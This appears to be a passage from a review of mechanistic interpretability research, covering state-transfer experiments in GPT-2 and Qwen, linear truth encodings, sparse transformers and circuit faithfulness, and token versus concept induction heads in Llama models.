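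A *sufficiency* test inserts the state into a run that lacks it to see whether the right operation appears, and a *necessity* test removes the state from a run that has it to see whether the operation disappears. Wrong-place controls copy a state at another layer or position, where the transfer should fail. In some experiments, Lu and colleagues also inserted artificial states, made by mixing several examples in a way that preserved the mean and covariance of the real states. If these worked too, the effect would depend on the general size and spread of the activations rather than on what a particular state contains.

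Several of the tests act on keys and values. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position. It compares a position's query with the keys of the positions it can read to set a weight for each, then uses those weights to average their values. Attention is the only step in a transformer that makes tokens depend on one another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out. Information from the control position can therefore reach a later position only through keys and values.

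### The toy model

Lu and colleagues began with a toy model small enough to search exhaustively. They looked for minimal sets of positions where replacing the state met a success threshold of 0.9. They found 45 such sets at layer 0, the first layer, and none at layer 1, so in this model the state can be replaced successfully only very early. All but one of the sets included the group of tokens around a position labelled `b_last`, apparently the last token of the second operand.

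A second experiment is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues wrote a constructed ("compiled") state at the control position and `b_last` in layer 0, which scored 0.349. Using either position alone did much worse, and the same intervention at layer 1 scored at the baseline. They call the two positions sufficient, but give no score for the intact toy model to compare with 0.349. They also don't describe a prescribed circuit for the toy model, so findings can't be checked against a known circuit as they can in InterpBench. The toy model mainly tests the search procedure. Positions chosen on the support set scored within 0.007 of positions chosen with knowledge of the query set.

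### Three operations in GPT-2

In GPT-2, Lu and colleagues used three operations: adding, subtracting and copying. The donor's control signal was not a word. It was an embedding that they had optimised until the model applied the right operation. Copying the state at the control position, at the output of layer 0, brought the receiver from chance almost to the donor's accuracy:

| Condition | Routing accuracy |
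|---|---|
| Receiver | 0.333 |
| Donor | 0.824 |
| Transferred state | 0.799 |
| "Centered" baseline state | 0.541 |
| Transferred state, keys reset to the baseline | 0.723 |
| Transferred state, values reset to the baseline | 0.611 |
| Transferred state, keys and values both reset | 0.541 |
| Baseline state, keys and values both taken from the transferred state | 0.799 |

The paper barely defines the centered baseline. This baseline scores well above chance, so it must still hold some information about the operation, and resetting to it removes only part of the signal.

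Lu and colleagues conclude that keys and values have separable roles but are "jointly required". Their results support the first claim better than the second. If the task required both, resetting either one would lower accuracy to 0.541, the level reached when both are reset. Resetting the keys lowers accuracy by only 0.076 and resetting the values by 0.188. Resetting both lowers it by 0.258, which is almost the sum. The interaction, as defined earlier, is 0.799 − 0.723 − 0.611 + 0.541 = 0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero given standard deviations of around 0.04 across the five training seeds. On average, keys and values contribute separately to accuracy, and values contribute more, although effects in opposite directions on different prompts could cancel out.

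The first MLP layer seems mainly responsible for preparing the signal. Transferring only that layer's output at the control position scored 0.789, while transferring only the attention output scored 0.344. A one-dimensional version of the patch scored within 0.01 of the full patch. This is not very surprising, because three fixed states can differ along at most two directions.

### What the architecture guarantees

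Resetting both keys and values gives exactly the baseline's score, and inserting both gives exactly the score of the transferred state. Lu and colleagues call this exact necessity and sufficiency, but the result may follow from the transformer's architecture.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) contains a proof of the general result. Take two runs, A and B, whose inputs differ only at certain positions. In every layer of run B, replace the keys and values at those positions with the ones from run A. Now consider any other position:

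1. It enters the first layer with the same vector in both runs, so its query is the same.
2. The keys and values it reads from unchanged positions are the same, and the swap has made the remaining ones the same too.
3. Its attention output therefore matches run A, and so does its MLP output, because an MLP layer works on one position at a time.
4. It enters the next layer with the same vector as in run A, and the argument repeats up to the final logits.

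The result doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it holds even for random weights. In the three-operation task, the baseline and transferred runs differ only in the state at the control position after layer 0. If Lu and colleagues swapped keys and values in every later layer, and the model produces its answer at a different position, the scores had to match. The paper doesn't specify which layers were swapped, but the standard deviations match as well as the means, as they would if the match were guaranteed. If it was guaranteed, the match shows that the code works but isn't evidence of a learned mechanism. Swapping only the keys or only the values is more informative, because the proof doesn't cover those swaps.

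The successful transfer is less surprising than it looks. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the prompts "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?" through a small model and replaced the second run's residual stream with that of the first, the donor. Whichever layer they chose, the output distribution necessarily matched the donor's exactly, because the model computes everything downstream from the residual stream. Lu and colleagues replaced the state at only one position, which doesn't guarantee a match. However, if their two prompts differ only in the control embedding, replacing that embedding would make the runs identical. By the end of layer 0, only one attention layer could have spread the difference to other positions. Almost any network in which the donor embedding works at all would therefore probably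 score close to the donor.

Transfer worked best at layer 0 and fell steadily to chance by layer 23, the last layer. No attention follows the last layer, so a state placed after it can't reach another position, and chance performance there is also guaranteed. The decline between those layers can show roughly when the other positions have read the signal. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) found a sharper version of this in ordinary text. When the state of "Italy" in a question about the capital was replaced with that of "France", models answered "Paris" if the replacement was made up to a certain layer and "Rome" if it was made later. Neither experiment shows where the model first computed the information, because, as *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) explains, replacing a whole residual state also replaces everything that earlier layers put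 into it.

### Reusing a state and relearning it

Lu and colleagues' main argument is about prompt tuning, which trains vectors in the prompt while the model's weights stay frozen. A trained vector may steer the model very well, but that doesn't show whether it uses a state the model already had or supplies a new one.

They compared the two cases in GPT-2 with addition and subtraction, where chance is 0.5. Copying the donor's state at the control position in layer 1 gave an accuracy of 0.9113, against 0.9422 for the donor, with no further training. They then trained embeddings at four positions in the prompt. With 800 training steps, all four did better than the transfer: 0.9590 at the control position, 0.9523 at `a`, 0.9547 at `b` and 0.9484 at `eq`. (These labels presumably stand for the two operands and the equals sign.) The cheapest settings that reached the transfer's accuracy were as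 follows:

| Trained position | Support examples | Steps | Examples × steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 16 | 200 | 3,200 | 0.9128 |
| `b` | 16 | 200 | 3,200 | 0.9225 |
| `a` | 8 | 800 | 6,400 | 0.9128 |
| `eq` | 32 | 800 | 25,600 | 0.9368 |

Copying a state involves no training, so if the receiver then applies the right operation, the information must have been in the copied state, and the later layers must already have been able to use it. This is *reuse*. A vector trained at `eq` is different, because gradient descent can put information there that the donor's run never held at that position. If the trained vector works, that shows that one can control the model from `eq`, but not that the model had stored the choice of operation there. Lu and colleagues call this *relocation*.

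*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in natural-language tasks. A task vector summarises a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to a prompt without worked examples makes the model perform the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained model from Meta, vectors extracted from real prompts were sensitive to position and lost much of their effect in late layers. Vectors trained by gradient descent worked at other positions and kept some effect there. A researcher who had only the trained vectors could easily conclude that position matters little in the model.

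The amount of training each position needed is weaker evidence than the contrast itself. The minimum was the same for the control position and `b`, so it doesn't identify the original location. The results with only four support pairs are better evidence, because the other positions stayed well below the control position even after longer training. Relocation was also harder with three operations, where 800 steps at `a`, `b` or `eq` reached only 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.798 for the transfer.

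The transfer is counted as needing no training, but that excludes the optimisation that produced the donor embedding. The comparison with weight training is also narrow, because Lu and colleagues applied LoRA, which trains a small correction to a weight matrix, to only one matrix in the first attention layer. Performance stayed at chance, but a larger update might have done better.

### What a learned embedding shows about pretraining

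Because the donor state comes from an optimised embedding, it may reflect what gradient descent can find more than what pretraining produced. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) tested such a search without any pretraining. They took a one-layer transformer with random weights and trained only six vectors at the start of its input. The task was to predict the flips of a coin with unknown bias, which requires estimating the bias from the flips so far. With the trained vectors, the network came close to the best possible predictor over the 50 flips used in tuning, but it got worse rapidly on longer sequences. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), random transformers solved four algorithmic tasks perfectly when only their embeddings and output layer were trained.

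However, Genewein and colleagues couldn't make a pretrained network optimal for a mixture of two coins no matter how they tuned the prefix, although tuning the weights worked. They cite Petrov and others, who found that tuned prefixes can bring out skills a pretrained model already has but can't teach it new ones. If that is true of GPT-2, the optimised embedding selected among operations the model could already carry out.

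The obvious way to test whether the result depends on pretraining is to repeat the whole experiment on GPT-2's architecture with random weights. If an embedding learned there also controlled the choice of operation, and its state also transferred, pretraining would not explain the result. Lu and colleagues report no such control. Their GPT-2 results show that one can switch the network between operations from one position, but not that training on text created the switch. Selection steps that models demonstrably learned from text would be better evidence that training creates such switches.

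### When one position or a few heads are not enough

Even in the three-operation task, where one position suffices for the transfer, the route from that position to the answer is spread across many attention heads. Lu and colleagues ranked the heads by importance on the support set and ablated the top 12, which lowered accuracy by 0.040. Ablating 60 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer lowered it by 0.004 on average and never by more than 0.015. The selected heads matter more than others, but ablating them removes less than a tenth of the 0.466 by which accuracy with the transferred state exceeds chance. Accuracy collapsed only when they ablated many more heads, while the top 40 were enough to recover an accuracy of 0.757. Some heads may be able to replace others, as the backup heads for name completion do.

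Tasks with longer outputs also need more of the state. When GPT-2 had to copy ten tokens, it copied 70.0% of them correctly with the full transferred state. Replacing only the baseline's keys and values gave 50.4%, and replacing its queries too gave 65.0%. The order was the same for outputs of two, three, five and eight tokens, where adding queries closed 61% to 72% of the gap between replacing only keys and values and using the full state.

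The proof about keys and values suggests why, since it covers only positions whose own state is the same in both runs. If the positions that produce the copied tokens also hold part of the control state, replacing the keys and values they read won't be enough, because their queries will still differ. Replacing the queries as well doesn't replace their residual streams, which feed the MLP layers and the output directly. This may be why 65.0% falls short of 70.0%.

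Other tests suggest that the state is spread over many positions. When Lu and colleagues corrupted the visible prompt, transferring states across the token positions still worked, but transferring only the first token's state did not. The absolute scores are hard to judge, however. In a twelve-token version, adding vectors in random directions got about 69% of tokens right. Lu and colleagues consider that result weak, but it is close to what the full state achieved with ten tokens.

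### The same test in Qwen

Lu and colleagues repeated the routing test in Qwen, a family of pretrained models from Alibaba. Copying the state at the operator token, which names the operation, raised the receiver's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the reverse swap lowered the donor's from 1 to 0. Copying at the last position of the prompt reached only 0.383. Values alone gave perfect routing and keys alone gave none, so the values account for the whole effect in Qwen, whereas they accounted for most of it in GPT-2. The result held when the wording changed, such as when "plus/minus" replaced "add/sub". Since these control signals appear to be ordinary words and not optimised embeddings, the Qwen experiments are more direct evidence of what pretraining produced.

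In the control, random keys and values with matched statistics scored 0.188 at first, but 0.863 when Lu and colleagues repeated the test with the receiver's prompt held fixed. Across a series of harder wordings, the random score fell from 0.852 to 0.488, while the score with the real values stayed at 1.0. Since random states can score so high, the swap may work partly by disrupting the receiver's state rather than by delivering the donor's.

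Lu and colleagues also shuffled the values among donors, which worked about as well as using the matching donor. A state that holds only the operation would behave this way if the shuffled donors shared an operation. But the high random scores make it hard to be confident that the values hold even that, and the researchers leave open what specifically the transferred values carry.

The right place also changed with the task format. In another version of the Qwen test, the best of ten candidates was the last prompt position, which had failed as a wrong-place control. Its query score was 0.860, against 0.247 for the runner-up. The place is therefore "fixed" only within one task format, after a search on its support set. When the answer options varied from prompt to prompt, no local transfer recovered the routing. Lu and colleagues also applied one unchanged procedure to prompts from IFEval,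 which tests instruction following, and BeaverTails, a collection of questions about harmful content. It recovered 3% and 10% of the difference between receiver and donor, respectively.

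## Carrying an explanation from a simple model to a pretrained one

The main thing Lu and colleagues carried from their toy model to GPT-2 and Qwen was a procedure for finding and testing a state. Other researchers hope that a simple model will explain a pretrained one. A simple model can correctly predict a pretrained model's behaviour even if the two work differently, but it explains the pretrained model's mechanism only if both perform the same steps.

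### Why a model might represent truth

In many language models, a single flat boundary in activation space separates true statements, such as "2 + 2 = 4", from false ones, such as "The capital city of France is Rome". In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a small transformer to show how such a *linear truth encoding* could arise, then looked for signs of the same process in pretrained models.

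Their explanation starts with the training text. If false statements tend to occur near other false statements, a model that detects one can better predict the next. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in a corpus of news articles with labeled events. Two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This is fairly weak support, because such labels generally record whether an event took place. In "the minister did not resign", the resignation would count as false even if the sentence is true.

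Their training examples have the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first pair which kind of example it is reading can predict y′ better. If there are many possible attributes, its average loss on y′ falls by

saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits

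This is one bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

### How normalisation produces a truth direction

The simplest version of the model has one layer, and its single attention head gives equal weight to every position so far. Each token has one dimension for its role as input and another for its role as a possible output. Training changes only the value matrix W, which determines what the head copies from each position. Leaving out positive coefficients, W learns to do the following:

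W(subject) = −(subject as input) + (its correct attribute as output)

W(attribute) = (the subject it belongs to, as input) − (attribute as output)

The two contributions cancel for "France, Paris" but not for "France, Rome", where four terms remain: minus France, plus Italy, plus Paris and minus Rome. The residual stream vector is therefore longer after a false statement than after a true one.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, despite the difference in length, no linear boundary between true and false statements exists at the attribute's position before layer normalisation. The true statements "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" together contain the same four tokens as the false statements "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so any linear score has the same total for both pairs. It therefore can't be above a threshold for both true statements and below it for both false ones.

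Normalisation solves this by dividing the vector by its length. The vector also includes a component for the token's position, which is the same in every example. If all coefficients equal 1, the vector at the attribute has length √2 after a true statement and √3 after a false one. Dividing by these lengths makes the position component 0.71 and 0.58 respectively, and a threshold of 0.64 separates the two values. The division also makes the model more confident about y′ after a true first pair, because dividing by a smaller number leaves larger logits.

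### Memorising first, then encoding truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all parts of a one-layer model, including its embeddings and attention, on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1, even in false examples, where that is a mistake. The truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model began to lower the probability of the memorised attribute after a false statement. The delay is understandable because the encoding reduces the loss by only 0.08 bits, and it grew longer as ρ increased. As the theory predicts, a linear classifier did no better than chance before normalisation but succeeded after it.

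Some details of the explanation changed as soon as the model became less simple. The truth direction emerges with fixed attention even if every training example is true, but not with trainable attention, because the head learns to attend to the current token and ignore the first pair. In four of five runs with three layers, the model computed truth at the first attribute and copied it to the next position, which a one-layer model can't do.

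The two phases also appeared in small transformers with MLP layers that learned natural-language facts, such as where a person works. However, Ravfogel and colleagues again paired true statements with true ones and false statements with false ones. The experiment shows that a more ordinary transformer can learn the encoding from paired data, but not that ordinary text provides enough signal to learn it.

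### The test on pretrained models

In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer to a question about someone's language was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues took the difference between the average "true" and "false" states at layer 11 and added a multiple of it at that layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so the direction of that difference affects behaviour. But any model that continues the pattern of its context would behave this way, whatever mechanism detects the pattern.

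Pythia-6.9B allows a closer test because its developer, EleutherAI, released checkpoints from throughout training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each checkpoint inputs made of four statements, of which the first three were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the fourth statement correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false context than after true context (the entropy gap), and how well a linear classifier could tell the two contexts apart. The last column gives the classifier's area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

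| Training step | Correct completions | Entropy gap | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the small model's two phases, because memorisation rises quickly and then levels off while the entropy gap keeps growing. But the early checkpoints don't fit well. In the small model, the encoding appeared only after memorisation was complete, whereas here, at step 3,000, the entropy gap had already reached 42% of its final value when memorisation had reached only 28%. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that pretraining keeps introducing new facts, which would make the phases overlap. The classifier's later gains are also hard to interpret,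 since its score on the untrained network was 0.12 away from chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the linear separation in Pythia, where the truth signal instead becomes readable gradually over many layers. They fairly describe their model as one possible way for a truth encoding to arise. The model correctly predicted that false context would make Pythia less certain and that a linear truth signal would develop, but it doesn't explain how Pythia computes that signal.

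### Training a language model with few connections

Another approach is to train on real text but constrain the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They started with dense matrices and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They gradually reduced the number they kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (dimensions of the residual stream), which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many of them.

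To measure how simple the resulting mechanisms are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used gradient descent to find the smallest set of *nodes* that reaches a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer, when every other node is fixed at its average activation. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or write to one residual channel. They measured a circuit's size by its number of *edges*, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. At the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's.

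The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. The first MLP layer reads the opening quotation mark. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
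4. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Ablating only the circuits severely impaired the model's performance on the tasks. But this doesn't show that the circuits are separable from the rest of the model. The two neurons and two attention channels in the quotation circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so removing them could affect other behaviours.

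### A prediction that also held in dense models

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If the model works this way, it should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02.

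Gao and colleagues found that the full sparse model failed on long nested lists, as predicted, and that dense models of similar capability failed in the same way. This suggests that the dense models also average, although a different mechanism could also get worse with length. Testing this would require finding the averaging step inside a dense model and intervening on it.

For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable capability.

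### Pruning can find a circuit the model doesn't use

A small circuit is useful only if it describes what the full model does. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on a model trained on short stories, found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks and mixed results on the third. But the pruning method also found circuits for a nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

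The circuits for real tasks could also mislead. In one, the original attention head attended to the earlier name, but the pruned head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that respond almost exclusively to names. Another task was to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people. The replication pruned the model 100 times with different random seeds, using only pairs of opposite gender. Of the 77 circuits that solved this task, many failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, where the full model was still correct 81% of the time.

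Normalisation is again part of the problem. Removing most nodes shortens the final vector, and normalisation then scales it up more than in the full model. A few nodes that only weakly favour the right answer can therefore look sufficient. In the replication, holding the scale at the full model's value made the circuits much larger.

These results are stronger evidence against one pruning method than against the published circuits. The replication used zero ablation, which replaces deleted nodes with zero, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Zero ablation also gave poor rankings in the tests by Geng and colleagues. The replication's author says that averages might have produced more faithful circuits, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task, and criticizes only the pruning algorithm, not sparse training itself.

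### Bridges between sparse and dense models

To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model and a set of *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations. Each attention layer and each MLP layer has a bridge before it. Each bridge has an encoder that maps dense activations to sparse ones and a decoder that does the reverse. The training loss penalizes translation errors. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's output and the output of hybrid runs, which begin in one model and finish in the other.

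In the main test, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel to the value it has for a single mark, used a bridge to translate that change, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they edited a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, which also had the intended effect, but a weaker one.

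The bridges transferred a method for editing a state. The tests show that the dense model holds information about the type of quotation mark in a form that can be changed from outside. They don't show that it has a separate detector neuron, or that a single attention head combines the detector with the type. If a dense model stored the quotation type along some direction, a bridge could learn to edit it regardless of how the model had computed it. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

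### Few active neurons instead of few connections

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, constrained the activations instead of the weights. Their main model has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the eight largest of the rest. The layer's output at each position is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors. The neurons can still connect to every residual channel, whereas weight sparsity guarantees that interactions are sparse too, as *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out. But constraining activations seems to require a smaller increase in model size than constraining weights. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that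 reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons for the same loss.

They looked for circuits behind single predictions and scored each circuit with two ratios:

faithfulness F = P(circuit alone) / P(full model)

completeness C = P(full model without the circuit) / P(full model)

P is the probability of the expected next word. A perfect circuit has F = 1 and a completeness score of C = 0, so lower C is better. The full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". A circuit of 11 neurons reached F = 0.95 and C = 0.2. Some of its neurons respond to particular words, others respond to hunger or to a named character, and later ones promote verbs and "eat" itself. Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

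For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached F = 0.95, and the median size was 12. These circuits include only MLP neurons, and the test leaves the attention heads running, so 12 neurons are not the whole mechanism. Zero ablation is less of a concern here than in ordinary models because nearly all the neurons are already at zero. But this sparsity also weakens the random control, in which ablating 11 random neurons had almost no effect. At most about 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons are active anywhere in a ten-word prompt, so a random set will usually contain none of them, and ablating random active neurons would be a fairer comparison.

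The completeness scores show that a faithful circuit need not be the only route to a prediction. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons reproduced 96.1% of the probability of "mirror", but ablating them still left 90.5% of it. If ablating all the neurons would leave almost nothing, the interaction between the circuit and the remaining neurons is about 1 − 0.905 − 0.961 = −0.87, close to the −1 of two fully redundant routes. For "better" in "She drank the hot soup and felt much", the circuit reproduced 97% of the probability and ablating it left only 4%, so that prediction depended almost entirely on the circuit. Interpretable neurons therefore don't guarantee separable routes, even within one small model.

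### What sparse models are good for

Sparse language models are useful test systems because, unlike compiled and trained-to-order circuits, they learn many behaviours from text and nobody chooses their circuits in advance. But this leaves researchers with no known circuits to check an explanation against. In the Sparse Transformer, they know which vectors each MLP layer adds up, but not which route produces an answer.

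This limited knowledge is enough to compare some methods. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. A transcoder uses a similar sum to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. Korznikov and colleagues trained both on one layer and compared the learned directions with the neurons' true output vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also did better under four other sparsity settings, so the result doesn't depend on an exact match with the model's own form. This is a reason to try transcoders on pretrained models, although the directions in those models may not resemble TopK neurons.

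The main objection to sparse models is that the sparsity constraint may create the separation that researchers then find. Korznikov and colleagues illustrate this problem with another experiment, in which they trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. The dense layer computed nearly the same function, but each of its neurons mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. Two layers can therefore do almost the same thing even if only one has separate neurons for separate concepts. The dense layer may still separate the concepts along other directions, but researchers can't infer this from the sparse layer alone.

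*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) tested the objection more directly by further training a dense GPT-2 to use sparser attention. The circuits found before and after this training overlapped by only about 40–50%. The paper concludes that the extra training reorganised the computation instead of just removing unimportant connections. Some of the difference may come from the circuit search, because different circuits can explain the same behaviour. Even so, the result makes it risky to infer a dense model's mechanism from its sparse version.

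Methods developed on sparse models may also fail on dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether one can explain what single weights do. This was possible for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not for a substantial fraction of the weights in dense models, including Pythia-70m. The paper proposes applying the method to dense models once researchers find a better way to divide up their weights, a problem that sparse training avoids.

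## Parallel routes to the same answer

In the small sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues, removing the three neurons that could produce "mirror" barely lowered the word's probability, so the model had another way to produce it. Researchers have also claimed to find parallel routes in much larger pretrained models, for copying text and, on considerably weaker evidence, for choosing pronouns.

### Copying tokens and copying words

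Suppose a text contains the word "waxwing", which a model may receive as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears again, "ax" is a good prediction for the next token. An *induction head* is an attention head that makes this kind of prediction. It attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability that the same token comes next.

In two-layer transformers, this takes two heads. A *previous-token head* in the first layer records at each position which token came before. The induction head at the second "w" can then search for a position that follows a "w", and it finds "ax". *some common confusion about induction heads* warns that people use the term both for this two-head mechanism and for any head that behaves this way, and that the mechanism does not fully describe even a two-layer model. *Not all induction heads are created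 equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) found that the induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B use different, context-dependent strategies when several earlier tokens are candidates.

Copying one token at a time can't easily explain translation, because "pommes de terre" and "potatoes" have different numbers of tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models also have *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of a whole word. The term "dual-route" comes from a theory of reading in which people can either sound out letters or recognise whole words. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" aloud as "parrot", so he could still reach the meaning but not the spelling.

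To find both kinds of head, Feucht and colleagues used prompts in which a string of random tokens appears twice, with the item to be copied following the string's first appearance. They also made a corrupted version with a different first half, so that there is nothing to copy. They then took one head's output from the clean run, at the last token before the copy should begin, and put it into the corrupted run. When the item is random tokens, a head gets a high *token copying* score if this swap raises the probability of the next token. When the item is a real name or phrase, a head gets a high *concept copying* score if the swap raises the probability of the item's second token, one step later. A head that promotes the second token probably carries the whole word.

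Single heads have tiny effects. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raises the probability of the second token by 0.0011, which is about ten times the effect of the second-best. Still, the rankings of token heads and concept heads overlap little, and the two scores don't correlate positively in any of the four models tested. The two kinds of head also attend to different positions. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to the first piece of the word and its concept heads to the last.

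### Removing each set of heads

Feucht and colleagues then ablated the top heads in each ranking by replacing their outputs with averages. Each prompt listed ten words and started a second list, such as their English translations, and the model had to supply the tenth entry. In Llama-2-7b the pattern was as follows:

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
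| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely unaffected | Accuracy drops sharply |
| Copying English words | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |

With 32 of its 1,024 attention heads ablated, all of them token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied. For example, "in many cases have caught myself" became "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

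An interchange intervention gives more direct evidence of what the concept heads carry. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while the model was processing a prompt to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then output the Chinese word for "child". Feucht (2026), in the talk *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, reports that such swaps succeed almost 40% of the time, close to the model's normal accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese.

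### How cleanly the two routes separate

In Llama-2-7b, nonsense copying and translation show a double dissociation. Each ablation destroys the ability that the other spares.

The two sets of heads separate less cleanly in the other models. Llama-3-8b behaves similarly, although it seems to use both sets for changing capitalisation. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads also reduces nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms, which leaves at most a single dissociation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two routes may still be partly fused in Pythia, which trained on 0.3 trillion tokens while the others had at least 2 trillion. Some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7b began as token copiers. Concept heads may not need to begin that way, though, because *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that they still develop under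 Hapax, a training scheme that removes the incentive to copy verbatim.

English copying survives the ablation of either set of heads, so the two routes may be redundant for this task. If nothing else in the model can copy English text, removing both sets should make copying collapse, and the interaction would be close to −1. But the published ablations remove only one set at a time, so they don't rule out that a third group of heads does the copying.

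The ablations also don't show what each head contributes. Translation depends on *function vector heads* as well, which carry information about the task, such as the output language. Ablating them damages translation much as ablating concept heads does, and in each Llama model, one head ranks first in both groups. Only swapping the heads' outputs revealed the difference between the groups. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of function vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model still translated the second prompt's word, but into English. The same kind of swap failed to change the output language from Chinese to Italian.

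The two sets of heads also extract different information from a single activation. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing on the activations of Llama-2-7b. Raw activations gave the right answer 47% of the time. Passing them through the concept heads' weights raised this to 80%, while the token heads' weights helped with spelling-based analogies such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Feucht later pointed out that, despite the paper's title, the concept heads' combined matrix isn't low-rank and so doesn't project onto a true subspace. Reducing the matrix to a few hundred dimensions works about as well but no better.

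### Three ways to choose a pronoun

For English copying, both routes give the same answer. In pronoun choice, different routes can give different answers, which should make them easier to tell apart. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, give the example of a text that calls a technician "they" and then a customer "she", before a last sentence about the technician leaves a gap for the pronoun. They propose three mechanisms for filling the gap:

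- *Group binding* retrieves the pronoun that the text attached to the technician, which gives "they".
- *Recency* repeats the latest pronoun, which gives "she".
- *Stereotype* uses the pronoun that the model associates with technicians, which is usually "he".

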